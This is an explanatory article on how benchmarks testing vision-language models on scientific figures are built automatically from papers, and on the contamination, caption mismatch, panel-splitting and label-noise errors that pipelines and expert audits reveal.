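# Building AI evaluation sets automatically from scientific papers: contamination, label noise and expert checking

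## How does a pipeline turn a published figure into a test question?

An evaluation set, or benchmark, is a fixed collection of questions with reference answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Many evaluation sets test whether vision-language models can read the figures in scientific papers, such as plots, diagrams, microscope images and medical scans. These models accept images and text as input and answer in text. An item is one question together with its figure and any answer options. The item's label is the answer treated as correct in the set.

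*SciDocBench* (2026), a test of work with whole scientific documents, contains questions that experts wrote by hand from 116 papers. Many other evaluation sets come from a pipeline, a chain of programs that collects figures from papers and has a model write some or all of the questions.

The main reason to build a pipeline is to save expert time. Roberts, Han and colleagues (2024), in *SciFIBench*, judged it unfeasible to have people accurately describe a large enough set of figures, and hard to do at all without knowledge of the field. That knowledge gets scarcer as the range of subjects grows. Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025), in *MuSciClaims*, drew on physics, chemistry and biology journals, and they concede that neither a doctoral student nor a professor could check the reasoning in all of them. Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M2-Verify*, call a full human check of their 469,264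 items infeasible. They paid reviewers with graduate degrees about $14 an hour, so if a reviewer spent three minutes on each item, a single pass would take some 23,500 hours and cost about $330,000.

Papers already contain descriptions of their figures. Each figure has a caption, and the body of the paper usually has at least one citing paragraph, which refers to the figure and describes what to notice in it. *Multimodal ArXiv* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected 6.4 million images and 3.9 million captions from 572,000 papers on arXiv, the open archive of preprints. With that much material, a pipeline can produce questions quickly. *VeriSciQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) produced up to 1,200 filtered items a day, using about 80 model calls for each item that passed the filters. According to *VeriSciQA*, builders face a trade-off. Question templates yield large but monotonous sets,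 experts yield correct but small ones, and models yield large and varied sets that contain errors.

### From the paper to the finished item

Suppose that Figure 3 of a biology paper has two panels, a line plot (a) and a bar chart (b). The panels share one caption, which makes this a compound figure. The caption is "Growth of wild-type and mutant yeast. (a) Cell density over 48 hours at 37 °C. (b) Cell density after 48 hours at three temperatures." The wild type is the normal strain, and both panels show both strains. The Results section includes the sentence "At 37 °C the mutant reached less than half the density of the wild type (Fig. 3a)."

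Builders first choose an archive, a range of dates, a list of fields and a licence. Lal and colleagues took open-access articles from *Nature Physics*, the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* and *Cell*. For *LiveXiv*, Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) take arXiv papers whose licence permits distribution, and they choose recent ones because the models under test are less likely to have been trained on them. Ansari and colleagues started instead from two older collections of figures and captions, MedICaT for medicine and SciMMIR for the other sciences. The choice of source largely determines the risk of training contamination, meaning that the source paper, the figure or the item itself is in a model's training data. It can also leave a few papers overrepresented. Roberts and colleagues found that one paper dominated their candidates from arXiv's artificial intelligence category,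 so they included only ten of its questions per task.

Next the software has to find the figures. Researchers often write technical papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language that uses explicit commands to name each image file and mark its caption. A program can find both by searching for those commands, and Li, Wang and colleagues built their whole collection this way. *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of redrawing figures as editable slides, also uses papers' source files. Its pipeline ranks the figures in each paper by caption words such as "overview" and "framework", and records the paper's version, the file path and the licence so that anyone can trace a figure back to where it came from.

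Figures are harder to extract from a PDF, which stores marks on a page, often with no indication of which marks make up a figure. A layout parser, a program that infers the regions of a page, has to estimate where the figure ends and the caption begins, and the pipeline then crops out the image. Shabtay and colleagues use a parser called DeepSearch, while the pipeline of *Sci-MMR* (2026), a set of 235 multi-step questions, uses MinerU. The curation stage of *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of judging figure quality, shows the kinds of faults extraction can produce: duplicates, images that are not figures, odd crops, clipped panels, and layouts that cannot be repaired. If the crop of the yeast figure lost the legend of panel a, nobody could tell which curve belongs to the mutant.

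Captions can also lose information. When Li, Wang and colleagues converted captions from LaTeX to plain text, they replaced every cross-reference with a placeholder. One astronomy caption in their collection now describes the plot as similar to another figure except at a different redshift, with a placeholder instead of that figure's number. A reader with only the caption and image cannot know what the plot shows.

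The pipeline next pairs each image with its caption. This is harder for compound figures, because one caption covers several images and each image needs only part of it. Li, Wang and colleagues store a main caption for the whole figure and, where the LaTeX source provides one, a sub-caption for each panel. Roberts and colleagues removed figures with subfigures from the computer science half of their set. Lal and colleagues keep the figure whole and record which panels a given claim concerns. The pipeline also pairs each figure with the paragraphs that cite it. In LaTeX source, it looks for the commands that refer to a figure. In ordinary text, it looks for strings such as "Fig.", but a naive program reads the full stop as the end of a sentence and cuts the claim in two. Pairing can introduce caption mismatch, where a caption is attached to the wrong image or panel, or does not describe what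 the image shows. An example would be attaching the words "at three temperatures" to panel a of the yeast figure.

A model can then write a question and an answer from the figure, its accompanying text, or both. For ArXivQA, the question set within *Multimodal ArXiv*, the prompt had a slot for the figure but none for the caption. In LiveXiv the model receives both. In VeriSciQA a text-only model writes the question and the correct answer from the caption and the citing paragraphs, without the figure. A model that works from the image can misread it, while one that works from the text can ask about something the figure does not show, such as why the mutant stopped growing. Either may also produce a question that can be answered from general knowledge without the yeast figure, such as what a plateau in a growth curve means. The label noise of the set is the share of items whose label is wrong,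 ambiguous or unsupported by the figure, and a good part of it probably enters at this stage.

Another possible problem is citation leakage, where unusual names, references or phrases in a question identify the source paper, so that a model can recall the answer or look it up. For example, if the yeast mutant's strain name appeared in only one paper, a question that used the name would identify that paper.

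Most of these items are multiple-choice, so the pipeline needs wrong options. A model can write them together with the answer, as in LiveXiv, or afterwards, as in VeriSciQA, where GPT-4o received the figure and the correct answer and added three plausible alternatives. Wrong options should be plausible, but some plausible options are correct. If the labelled answer is "about 20 hours", for example, "between 18 and 24 hours" is not wrong. The correct answer can also stand out because it is longer or more precise than the other options, or because it appears too often in the same position. Li, Chen and colleagues shuffle the options so that each letter is correct equally often.

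The pipeline then filters out candidate questions that look bad. Two automatic filters are common. A no-image test gives a model the question without the figure to see whether the text alone reveals the answer. An agreement filter keeps an item only if a second model accepts or reproduces the label. Filtering can remove most of the candidates. For VeriSciQA, Li, Chen and colleagues processed 44,345 papers, from which a model extracted 680,877 claims. The model turned 261,116 of these into questions with answers. Checks on the text left 55,372 items, and a check against the figure left 20,272, or 3.0% of the claims.

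The amount of human work at this stage varies widely. For *PlotGround* (2026), which tests recovering data from plots in biology preprints, people audited all 1,205 candidate questions and kept 1,119. For *SciFigBench* (2026), which selected 4,352 figures of methods from 20,000 conference papers, twenty annotators, each with more than three hours of training, checked every automatic annotation. *Sci-MMR* uses experts only for the steps that need scientific judgement. LiveXiv's pipeline produces a finished set with no person involved.

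Some builders prefer items that current models get wrong, because easy items do not separate one model from another. But an item that a strong model gets wrong may be mislabelled rather than hard, so this filter selects for label errors as well as difficulty. Roberts and colleagues filtered for difficulty only after people had checked the pool, which is safer than filtering first.

The last step is release. Licences may forbid redistributing the images, so the release plan for *ReFigBench* consists of metadata, annotations and scripts for rebuilding the set from the original papers. Publication also creates a second route to training contamination, because anything on the open web can end up in the next model's training data. Some collections, including ArXivQA and VeriSciQA, are intended for training. Both draw their figures from the 6.4 million images of *Multimodal ArXiv*, as does half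 of SciFIBench, which is a test, so the same figure can appear in both training and test data.

### The caption as the label

Pipelines differ most in where the label comes from. In SciFIBench, Roberts and colleagues use the published pairing of figure and caption as the label, so they don't have to write answers. In one task, the model receives a figure and has to pick its caption from five options. In the other, it receives a caption and has to pick the matching figure from five. The benchmark has 2,000 questions, half from computer science and half from other fields.

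Everything then turns on the four wrong options. For the computer science half, Roberts and colleagues began with about 94,000 pairs of figures and one-sentence captions. They removed duplicates and ran each pair through a version of CLIP, a model that converts images and texts into lists of numbers (embeddings), so that similar content receives similar numbers. They joined the image embedding and the text embedding of each pair into one vector of 2,048 numbers. For a chosen pair with vector q, the wrong options come from the k pairs whose vectors x have the smallest distance ‖q − x‖. Because the vector is simply the two embeddings laid end to end, the squared distance splits into two parts:

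‖q − x‖² = ‖q_image − x_image‖² + ‖q_text − x_text‖²

A near neighbour must resemble the original in both picture and wording. For nearly all the models tested, this produced harder questions than choosing neighbours by picture alone or wording alone.

Scores on a set like this depend largely on the wrong options. In 2024 GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, chose the right caption for 75.4% of the computer science figures when the wrong options were near neighbours, and for 99.6% when they were random captions. The figures and labels were the same in both cases.

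A neighbour that is too close may fit the figure as well as the true caption does, so Roberts and colleagues dropped neighbours below a distance threshold. They ranked the remaining questions by difficulty and had people review the hardest ones in each category. The reviewers removed questions with ambiguous choices or captions that depend on context, such as those that mention "Exp. 1" without explaining it. For the final selection, they favoured questions that GPT-4V or Gemini Pro Vision had answered incorrectly. The other half of the set, which uses figures from fields outside computer science, went through the same steps.

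The advantage of caption labels is that they are correct whenever extraction and pairing worked, and no model has to understand the figure. However, the questions they produce are narrow. A model can match "cell density over 48 hours" to the right plot by reading the axis titles, without using the curves.

### A model's answer as the label

In ArXivQA, the questions were written by GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of 2023. Li, Wang and colleagues drew 35,000 images at random from their collection and prompted the model to write challenging, college-level multiple-choice questions about each, with answer options, the correct choice and a rationale. They parsed the output and discarded samples that lacked options or a rationale, which left about 100,000 questions. This filter checks the format of the output but not whether the answers are correct.

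Shabtay and colleagues generate questions about figures in two steps. First, GPT-4o receives the figure and its caption and describes the figure in as much detail as it can, including any numbers. Then it receives the figure again with this description and writes several questions, each with a correct answer and three wrong ones. In this second step, the researchers instruct GPT-4o to fool another vision-language model and to write wrong options that differ only subtly from the correct answer but are still clearly wrong. The process is shorter for tables. GPT-4o receives an image of the table and its contents as text, then writes questions that require arithmetic or common-sense reasoning.

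The first version of LiveXiv contains 7,328 questions on figures and 9,000 on tables, drawn from 250 papers, 25 in each of ten fields. That is about 65 questions per paper, probably far more than a person would write, even after filtering with a no-image test using one model and an agreement filter using another. Shabtay and colleagues planned to add a batch of similar size every month.

In the two-step design, a detailed description gives the model more material for questions, but an error in the description can carry over into the question. If the description of the yeast figure puts the mutant's plateau at 28 hours instead of 20, the question, the answer and the three wrong options can all follow from that misreading, and they will be consistent with one another.

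A model-written label is right only if the model can already do what the question tests, and no prompt removes this limitation. The model can choose questions about the parts of a figure it reads with confidence, but it is hard to tell how much this helps. When Shabtay and colleagues gave GPT-4o the finished figure questions in 2024, it picked its own earlier answer only 60.3% of the time. Some of those disagreements must be errors in the answering and some may be errors in the labels, but the score alone does not distinguish them.

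### An author's claim as the label

A paper also contains its authors' interpretations of its figures. Lal and colleagues, Ansari and colleagues, and Li, Chen and colleagues each use these interpretations differently.

For MuSciClaims, Lal and colleagues search the Results section of each article for sentences that refer to a figure. They leave out introductions and discussions, where authors speculate more. A sentence qualifies if it has between 40 and 800 characters, has at least eight words and refers to a single figure in the main text. People then keep the sentences that the figure clearly supports. Each test item consists of the figure, its caption and the sentence, and the model has to decide whether the figure supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither.

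If every claim were true, a model could score perfectly by always answering "supported", so annotators edited each claim to make it false. They reversed a direction ("high concentration" to "low concentration"), swapped the two sides of a comparison, changed a number, or broke the link between an observation and the conclusion drawn from it. A third version, labelled "neutral", pairs the original claim with a different figure from the same paper. The 505 original claims become 1,515 items, of which 918 are in biology, 309 in chemistry and 288 in physics.

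Three annotators checked a portion of the edits, and all three agreed every time that the edited claim contradicted the original. This is reassuring about the editing, but the check compared the two claims with each other, not with the figure. Lal and colleagues state that they rely on the published articles being right. Their annotators were graduate students who could read figures well but had limited knowledge of the fields, and were told to avoid edits that went beyond what they understood. The neutral items also carry a small risk, since another figure in the same paper may bear on the claim.

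Ansari and colleagues use models for the same work. For the medical part of M2-Verify, they select figures that the original authors discuss with verbs such as "show", "demonstrate" or "indicate". A model receives the figure, the caption and the citing paragraph and extracts a claim. If the model can verify the claim from the caption alone, the pipeline discards it. A model then writes the false version. In medicine, it chooses from seven kinds of edit, which include swapping normal and abnormal, changing a measurement, changing the diagnosis and shifting to a neighbouring part of the body. The prompt forbids simply inserting "not", and the pipeline drops many of the easy edits at random so that subtle ones make up more of the set. Outside medicine, the pipeline uses more standard forms of negation. A model also writes an explanation of about 100 words for each label. Another model call scores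 how well the figure and caption justify the label from 1 to 10, and the pipeline rejects items that score 4 or below.

The resulting set has 469,264 claims, 15,953 of them medical, and is about 300 times the size of MuSciClaims. Experts reviewed samples of it. Building a set at this scale can introduce errors at two steps. First, a model extracts each claim, and its version may include slightly more or less than the authors wrote. Second, an edit meant to make a claim false may leave it partly true. If a scan shows a lesion that reaches from the thalamus into the basal ganglia, a claim edited to place the lesion in the basal ganglia instead of the thalamus is still partly true, but it is labeled "refuted".

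VeriSciQA's method falls between taking labels from a paper's claims and having a model write them. Li, Chen and colleagues have a model break the paragraphs that cite a figure into short statements of what the figure shows, and turn each statement into a multiple-choice question. The answer comes from the paper's own text, and they keep the question only if a vision-language model reaches the same answer from the figure and caption. They argue that an error in the text and an error in reading the image are unlikely to coincide, whereas two models that look at the same image may well make the same mistake.

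### Three kinds of item from one figure

Here is what the yeast figure could become under each approach. The caption item uses only panel a because SciFIBench's rules for computer science would exclude a compound figure.

| Where the label comes from | The item | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The caption | Which caption belongs to this plot? (A) Cell density of wild-type and mutant yeast over 48 hours at 37 °C. (B) Cell density of wild-type and mutant yeast over 48 hours in low glucose. (C) Cell density of two mutant yeast strains over 72 hours. (D) Survival of wild-type and mutant yeast after heat shock. (E) Cell density of wild-type and mutant bacteria at 37 °C. | A |
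| A model's answer | After roughly how many hours does the mutant's curve level off? (A) 12 (B) 20 (C) 28 (D) 36 | B |
| An author's claim, unchanged | At 37 °C the mutant reached less than half the density of the wild type. | Supported |
| An author's claim, edited | At 37 °C the mutant reached more than half the density of the wild type. | Contradicted |

The same fault affects these items very differently. If the pipeline attaches the words for panel b to panel a, the caption item marks a wrong answer as correct. The claim items keep their labels because the figure number in the paper's own sentence links them to the figure, although the confused caption may mislead whoever answers. The question about the plateau may also remain valid if the model that wrote it relied on the curves and not on the caption.

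If instead the model misreads the time axis and mistakes 28 hours for 20, only its own item is wrong, because the caption and the authors' sentence do not depend on that reading.

Now suppose the paper's text is wrong, and the plot shows the mutant at 55% of the wild type's density. The caption and the plateau question are still correct, but both claim items have the wrong label. The original sentence is false but labeled "supported", and the edited sentence happens to be true but is labeled "contradicted". A model that reads the plot correctly loses both points. In MuSciClaims, a person compares the claim with the figure before it is edited and might notice the error, whereas M2-Verify uses a model for that first comparison.

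## When does a caption fail to match its figure?

Caption mismatch has four main causes. The pipeline can attach the wrong caption to an image or crop the image badly. It can split a compound figure and give one panel the text of another. A correctly matched caption can describe things the image cannot show, or fit several figures equally well. The paper's authors can also make a mistake in the caption. Better software can reduce the extraction and splitting faults, but it cannot repair a vague caption or an author's error.

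### Lost captions and bad crops

Journal web pages are probably the safest source for matching figures to captions. Lal and colleagues took their figures and captions from the HTML of each article, where a figure and its caption sit in the same block of code. With a PDF, a program has to infer the pairing from the layout.

Hallitschke, Eickhoff and Berens (2026), in *Scientific Domain Knowledge Improves Vision-Language Fundus Models*, describe a program that pairs figures with captions for a collection of eye images from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. For each candidate figure on a page, the program scores every block of text. The score rises if the block contains the word "figure", lies close to the image, lines up with it or sits below it. The score falls if something else lies between the text and the image, or if the text sits diagonally from the image. The program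 then pairs figures with captions by score and distance, and uses rules of thumb when two captions could go with the same figure. Pairing would be harder for a journal that prints captions above its figures.

The program checks each extracted figure against the copies that PubMed Central stores separately. It compares the image's appearance, its proportions, the figure number and the caption text, and accepts a match if any two agree. Because the first two concern only the image, a figure with the wrong caption could still pass. The program extracted 74,121 figures from 18,395 articles and nothing from another 6,386, about a quarter of the total.

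*FigEx2* (Song, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss. Of 346,567 compound figures collected from PubMed Central, 16.3% had no caption. Published figures nearly always have one, so the collecting software probably lost most of the missing captions. Pipelines that need captions discard these figures, which makes the set smaller but not less accurate. A wrong caption does more damage because the item looks complete. Neither of these counts includes wrong captions, and someone has to look at the figure-caption pairs to measure how common they are.

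Software can catch some bad crops by their size, shape or colour. The pipeline behind *SciFigQual-Bench* deletes images that are under 50 pixels on a side, more than 20 times as long as they are wide, or almost entirely one colour. It flags any crop with more than three times the median area for its paper, and may cut it again using the caption's position as an anchor. If the second attempt fails, it keeps the original crop and marks it. It also drops papers with too many unusable figures. After all the filters, 1,144 of 62,694 papers remained. Rules like these would miss a crop of the yeast plot without its legend, because its size and shape would be normal.

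### One caption for several panels

About 75% of the figures in *MedICaT* (2020), a collection of medical images and captions, are compound, meaning they contain several panels. A pipeline that needs one description per image has to find the panels, divide the caption and match each part to its panel. *Open-PMC-18M* (Baghbanzadeh, Ashkezari and colleagues, 2025) used a panel detector trained on 500,000 artificial compound figures to produce 18 million pairs of panels and captions. An error rate of 1% would make 180,000 of those pairs wrong.

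Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PhenoLIP*, measured how well a detector finds panels in medical figures from PubMed Central. Clinical experts drew a box around every panel in 200 randomly chosen compound figures, and the researchers compared these with the detector's boxes. Precision, the share of the detector's boxes that matched an expert's box, was 94.1%. Recall, the share of the experts' boxes that the detector found, was 92.7%. The F1 score combines the two:

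F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score here is 93.4%. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a detector cannot score well by drawing boxes everywhere or by drawing only its few highest-confidence boxes.

The result depends on what counts as a match. Liang and colleagues required the overlap of two boxes to be at least half of the total area they cover. This is lenient, since a box around exactly the left half of a panel would pass. Hallitschke and colleagues tested their own detectors at two overlap thresholds, 50% and 90%. They scored them by mean average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. For panels and their letters, the score fell from 0.906 at the lower threshold to 0.463 at the higher one. Some of that drop probably comes from the letters, which are so small that an error of a few pixels matters. The score for a second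 detector, which looked for the individual images inside the panels, fell only from 0.892 to 0.787.

The detectors' mistakes included cutting off text at the edge of a panel, dividing figures wrongly when the panels weren't labelled with letters, and splitting single images in two where a guide line drawn on the image looked like a border.

A detector's performance also varies between collections. At the half-overlap threshold, the system built by Song and colleagues scored 0.906 on their own biology figures and 0.405 on figures from *MedICaT*. The 93.4% from *PhenoLIP* is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work on other papers.

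Dividing the caption requires some judgement. In the pipeline for *MedicalNarratives* (2025), GPT-3.5 Turbo splits the caption at the panel labels, removes the labels, and copies any text about the whole figure into every part. The caption for panel a of the yeast figure would be "Growth of wild-type and mutant yeast. Cell density over 48 hours at 37 °C." That works well here, but if the caption ended with "Bars show standard deviation", the correct split would depend on whether this applied to both panels or only to the bar chart.

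Some captions have no letters to split at. *MedICaT* includes a figure whose caption describes the panels from right to left, so a program that assigns the text to panels from left to right would mismatch them. In other figures, one letter covers several images. Older programs cut figures into the smallest possible pieces and did not preserve which pieces shared a description. *A Two-stage Framework for Compound Figure Separation* (2021) proposes finding the letters first and using them to decide where to cut. Hallitschke and colleagues excluded 16 of the 1,901 figures they annotated, either because no set of boxes could separate the panels or because parts of the caption described arrows and other marks instead of panels.

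The last step is to match the text to the panels. If the number of panels differs from the number of pieces of text, the pipeline of Liang and colleagues keeps the figure whole, with its full caption. Otherwise, a vision-language model receives the figure with numbered boxes drawn on it and assigns a piece of text to each box. Comparing the counts is a sensible safeguard, but it misses errors that cancel out, such as when the detector merges two panels and splits a third.

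Clinical experts then judged a random sample of 300 matched pairs and found that the text accurately described the panel in 92.7% of them. About 22 pairs were therefore wrong, and with a sample of this size the true error rate could plausibly be between 5% and 11%. A language model had cleaned up the captions first, so some of the errors may come from rewriting rather than matching. Even so, the experts measured the fault directly. For the evaluation set that accompanies the collection, Liang and colleagues had experts review every candidate pair instead of relying on the pipeline's accuracy.

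Confusion between panels can also affect what a model writes later. In *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2025) built training data from compound figures, including worked examples that select the relevant panels before answering a question. Five medical reviewers rated a random sample of 100 examples, and a second review of those with low ratings confirmed that 9 of the 100 had serious errors in how they used the images. The other examples did not get a second review, so 9% is probably a minimum.

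### Errors inside the figure

Some pipelines go further and mark the parts of a single diagram. For *SciFigBench*, software located the text, boxes and arrows in all 4,352 diagrams, and annotators then corrected the output. Measured against the corrected version, the software had an F1 of 82.21%. Its performance varied widely between types of element:

| Element | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
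| Text | 95.46% | 95.72% | 95.59% |
| Boxes | 57.01% | 71.80% | 63.56% |
| Arrow ends | 67.78% | 87.07% | 76.23% |
| All elements | 76.96% | 88.23% | 82.21% |

About 23% of the elements the software marked were wrong, and it missed about 12% of those it should have found. The F1 of 82% combines these two rates, so it does not mean that 18% of the annotations were wrong. The errors include missing and invented elements, misread words, and arrowheads mistaken for tails. The software also made errors when linking arrows to boxes, attaching only 71.33% of the arrow ends it located correctly to the right box. If mistakes at the two ends of an arrow were independent, only about half of the arrows would connect the right pair of boxes.

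These scores describe the software's output before human correction, so they don't measure the label noise in the finished set. They may also overstate the software's performance, because the annotators corrected its output instead of annotating each figure from scratch, and anything that both the software and the annotators missed was not counted as an error. The check did not involve captions, so it doesn't estimate caption mismatch.

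### Captions that the image cannot confirm

Authors write captions for people who have the rest of the paper, so a caption can include facts that the figure doesn't show. The yeast figure's caption gives the temperature as 37 °C, which is correct and useful, but readers couldn't tell from the curves whether it was 37 °C or 30 °C. A pipeline that treats every statement in the caption as visible in the figure will generate a question about the temperature that nobody can answer from the plot.

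For *SciFigQual-Bench*, at least three trained raters scored each of 1,200 figures from computer science conferences and gave reasons for their scores. The researchers then sorted the figures by keywords in the raters' comments on the captions. For 138 figures (11.5%), a comment described an outright mismatch. One caption, for example, describes a red bar as showing training time, but the plot has no such bar. For another 613 (51.1%), the comments mentioned only omissions, such as a caption that describes six histograms as statistics about the data without explaining what each one shows. For the remaining 449 (37.4%), the comments noted no defect.

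These percentages are rough. The keyword sort depends on how the raters phrased their comments, and *SciFigQual-Bench* does not describe the raters as experts. On a ten-point scale, two raters' scores for the same caption were within one point of each other in only 52.5% of pairs, compared with 84.8% for layout. Much of the disagreement was about how complete a caption should be. The 138 mismatches may also have different causes, since a missing bar could be the author's mistake or the result of a bad crop.

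An incomplete caption may be good enough for a reader, but it makes a poor label if it also fits other figures. This is a particular problem for SciFIBench, because a wrong option chosen for its similarity to the true caption may also be correct. The yeast item in the previous section has this flaw. Its options A and B are identical except that A has "at 37 °C" where B has "in low glucose". Unless the plot is labelled with the conditions, either could be right.

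Human filtering is therefore essential. From spot checks, Roberts and colleagues estimate that about 20–25% of the unchecked questions were faulty, compared with "at most a few percent" of the checked ones. The main text does not report how many questions they spot-checked or what share human reviewers rejected. The estimate for unchecked questions also comes from a difficult group, the next 5,000 per task after those in the reviewed pool, so it should not be applied to caption questions in general.

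The choice of wrong options affects people as well as models. Five students answered 25 of the checked computer science questions and chose the right caption 86.4% of the time on average. When the wrong options were random captions, the one person tested got every question right. The students were not necessarily experts in the relevant fields, so their mistakes do not prove that the remaining questions were faulty.

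### Mistakes by the authors

Even if the pipeline works perfectly, the paper itself may be inconsistent. Authors may update a plot and forget the text, copy a caption from an earlier figure, or change their notation halfway through. *PRISMM-Bench* (Selch, Hou and colleagues, 2025) collects real examples of such inconsistencies from the public peer reviews of ICLR, a machine learning conference. In one paper, the figure and the text define the same reward function differently.

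One dataset of inconsistencies in scientific papers draws on 18,009 reviews of papers submitted to 2024 and 2025 conferences. A language model searched the reviews for complaints about inconsistencies and found 6,056 candidates. Annotators compared these with the papers, marked the conflicting passages or images, and confirmed 384 inconsistencies in 353 papers. The most common type was a conflict within a figure (23.7%), followed by a conflict between a figure and the text (21.9%). Others involved tables or equations.

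This is good evidence that author errors exist and can survive in a public PDF, but it does not show how common they are in the literature. Selch and colleagues looked only at papers that were rejected or withdrawn and whose authors had not replied to the reviewers, because they had found in an earlier search that authors who replied usually fixed such problems. The sample therefore contains unusually many uncorrected errors. But it includes only errors that a reviewer mentioned, the language model picked up and an annotator could confirm, so nobody knows how many others the same papers contain.

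Selch and colleagues also report that reviewers flagged at least one inconsistency in 17.0% of all submissions to the 2025 conference. Because this figure covers submissions to one conference before revision, it could overstate the rate in published papers, which authors have had a chance to correct, or understate it if reviewers miss many errors. The risk for an evaluation set also depends on where its papers come from, because a preprint archive such as arXiv contains papers that no reviewer has seen.

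Even careful pairing can fail when an author makes a mistake. In one paper in *SciFigQual-Bench*, the text refers to panel (c) for the distribution of news topics, but the figure shows it in panel (e). A pipeline that followed the panel letter would attach the statement to the wrong chart. More accurate extraction would not help, because the published paper contains the wrong letter.

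## How often are machine-written answers wrong?

A model that writes questions can get the answers wrong even when the caption fits the figure and the paper is accurate. Li, Chen and colleagues counted such errors in ArXivQA, a set that GPT-4V wrote from figures and that its builders filtered only for format. They compared the question, options, label and written rationale of 100 randomly drawn items with the figures, and judged 37 items to be faulty.

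The 37% figure comes from one set, written by a 2023 model that worked without captions, so it is not an estimate for questions that models write today. It also combines several kinds of fault, and some of the faulty items have a correct label.

### Wrong answers and bad questions

In 19 of the 37 faulty items, the question or the answer did not agree with the figure. The figure in one of these items plots the chance of an outage in a wireless network against the probability that a relay is active. The question asks where one curve reaches its lowest outage, and the labelled answer is 0.6. GPT-4V's rationale is that the line falls until about 0.6 and then levels off. Li, Chen and colleagues class this as a misreading of the chart. The rationale is doubtful even without the chart, because if the line is flat after 0.6, the outage is about as low at 1.0, which is also an option.

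In seven items, the question did not fit the figure's purpose. One figure illustrates an embedding space, in which a model places similar content close together. GPT-4V treated it as an ordinary photograph and wrote a question about its main subject, with the label "Elephant near water and wall". The picture may well contain an elephant, but the question ignores the embedding space.

Six items could be answered without their figures. For example, "What does 'exponential moving average' refer to?" is correctly labelled "Smoothing technique for trends", but anyone who knows the term can choose that answer.

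The other five needed knowledge from elsewhere in the paper. In one, coloured squares stand for pairs of emotions, and the question is which pair is least likely to occur together. GPT-4V chose disgust and fear because their square is the lightest. That answer is right only if the squares show how often emotions occur together and lighter means rarer, which a reader would need the paper to check.

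Li, Chen and colleagues do not say how many of the 37 labels are false. The 19 items that disagree with the figure are the most likely to have false labels, although these can include questions about things the figure doesn't contain, which have no right option. The five items that depend on the rest of the paper also count as label noise, because the figure alone does not support their labels. That makes 24 in 100, or 31 if all seven off-purpose questions are included.

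A sample of 100 gives only a rough figure, and Li, Chen and colleagues had some reason to be strict because they were building a rival set. They also ran a larger study in which ten computer science graduate students scored 200 ArXivQA items from 1 to 5, with two students per item, without knowing where the items came from. The average for factual correctness was 3.96. This average can't be converted into an error rate, but it limits the share of ratings that could have been 1, the score for a completely wrong item. If that share were f, the mean could be at most 5 − 4f, so f was no higher than 26%. That is compatible with the 19 mismatches in the audit.

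### Why models write wrong answers

Li, Chen and colleagues say the errors occur because models hallucinate, reporting things that are not in the image, and because the model writing the question has less context than someone reading the paper.

Hallucination is easy to provoke. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) asked models about chart labels that had been blurred and couldn't be worked out from the rest of the figure. When the hidden label in one chart was "Academic Funding", GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the chart. It invented an answer in 96% of such cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro admitted uncertainty in 71%. The two models were much closer on intact charts, where they answered 78.4% and 81.0% of questions correctly, so a good score on clean figures is a poor guide to what a model does when it can't read something.

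These rates apply only to unreadable labels, but pipelines do produce them through bad crops and low resolution. Given the yeast plot without its legend, a model that behaves like GPT-5.2 would probably name the two curves anyway and write a question about them.

Models also misread legible figures. *CrossPanel* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on figures with several panels and, for 251 questions, checked the explanation as well as the chosen answer. For every model, the most common error was in the local step of reading, comparing or calculating values. Sometimes a model read a value correctly but for the wrong thing. In a question about the shapes of human and mouse samples, one model followed the human group's plot correctly when the task required the mouse group. The equivalent error in the yeast figure would be to read the wild type's plateau correctly and report it as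 the mutant's. A wrong label produced this way is hard to spot because the number does appear in the figure and the rationale is coherent.

A correct choice can also rest on a false account of the figure. Depending on the model, between 8.42% and 56.64% of correct answers came with an explicit factual error. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with 16 of 190. GPT-6 Astra did the grading, using reference records that people had reviewed. ArXivQA includes a rationale with every label, so an audit of the labels alone would miss such errors, and a model trained on the rationales would learn from them.

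The second cause, missing context, probably explains most of the questions that miss the figure's purpose, can be answered without the figure or depend on the rest of the paper. The body of a paper defines the symbols, describes the experiment and explains what the figure is meant to show. Without it, a model relies on general knowledge. This explanation is plausible, but Li, Chen and colleagues did not test it by giving the same model the missing text. They did, however, compare ArXivQA with SPIQA, a 2024 set whose question writer also had the paragraphs citing the figure. Their student raters gave SPIQA higher scores for factual correctness (4.19 against 3.96), fit with the figure's purpose (4.34 against 4.06) and being answerable without the rest of the paper (4.52 against 4.18). The comparison is imperfect because the raters saw no captions for the ArXivQA items, which alone could make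 those items seem to depend more on the paper.

An experiment by Lu and colleagues is more direct, although it tested answering questions, not writing them. On 57 questions, they told Qwen3.5-35B-A3B which object and experimental conditions to look at, without revealing the measurement. The model made the required observation on 13 more questions than without this help, a gain of 22.81 percentage points. Giving it extra close-up sections of the image instead made little difference, so much of the difficulty for this model was knowing where to look. Two other models gained most from having both kinds of help.

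Giving the model more context introduces other errors. Li, Chen and colleagues examined 50 candidate questions for VeriSciQA that had been written from the paragraphs citing a figure and had failed the final check against that figure. Of these, 25 referred to something that the figure did not show or showed differently. In most of those 25, the model had invented details while writing the question, and in the others the paper's own description did not match its figure. Another 16 questions needed information from elsewhere in the paper, and 9 were sound. Because the sample included only rejected questions, it shows the kinds of errors that occur but can't be used to estimate how common they are among all candidates.

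### Errors in medical reasoning traces

Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.5 in May 2026 to write their worked examples from compound medical figures. Each example is a reasoning trace that starts with the choice of panels, then describes each one and ends with a final answer. Besides the question and the images, the model had the help of a list of the relevant panels and a draft answer from an earlier step of the pipeline.

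In the random sample of 100 traces, medical reviewers confirmed serious errors in the use of the images in 9 traces, in the medical reasoning in 6, and in the final answer in 8. One trace can contain several of these errors, so between 9 and 23 traces have at least one.

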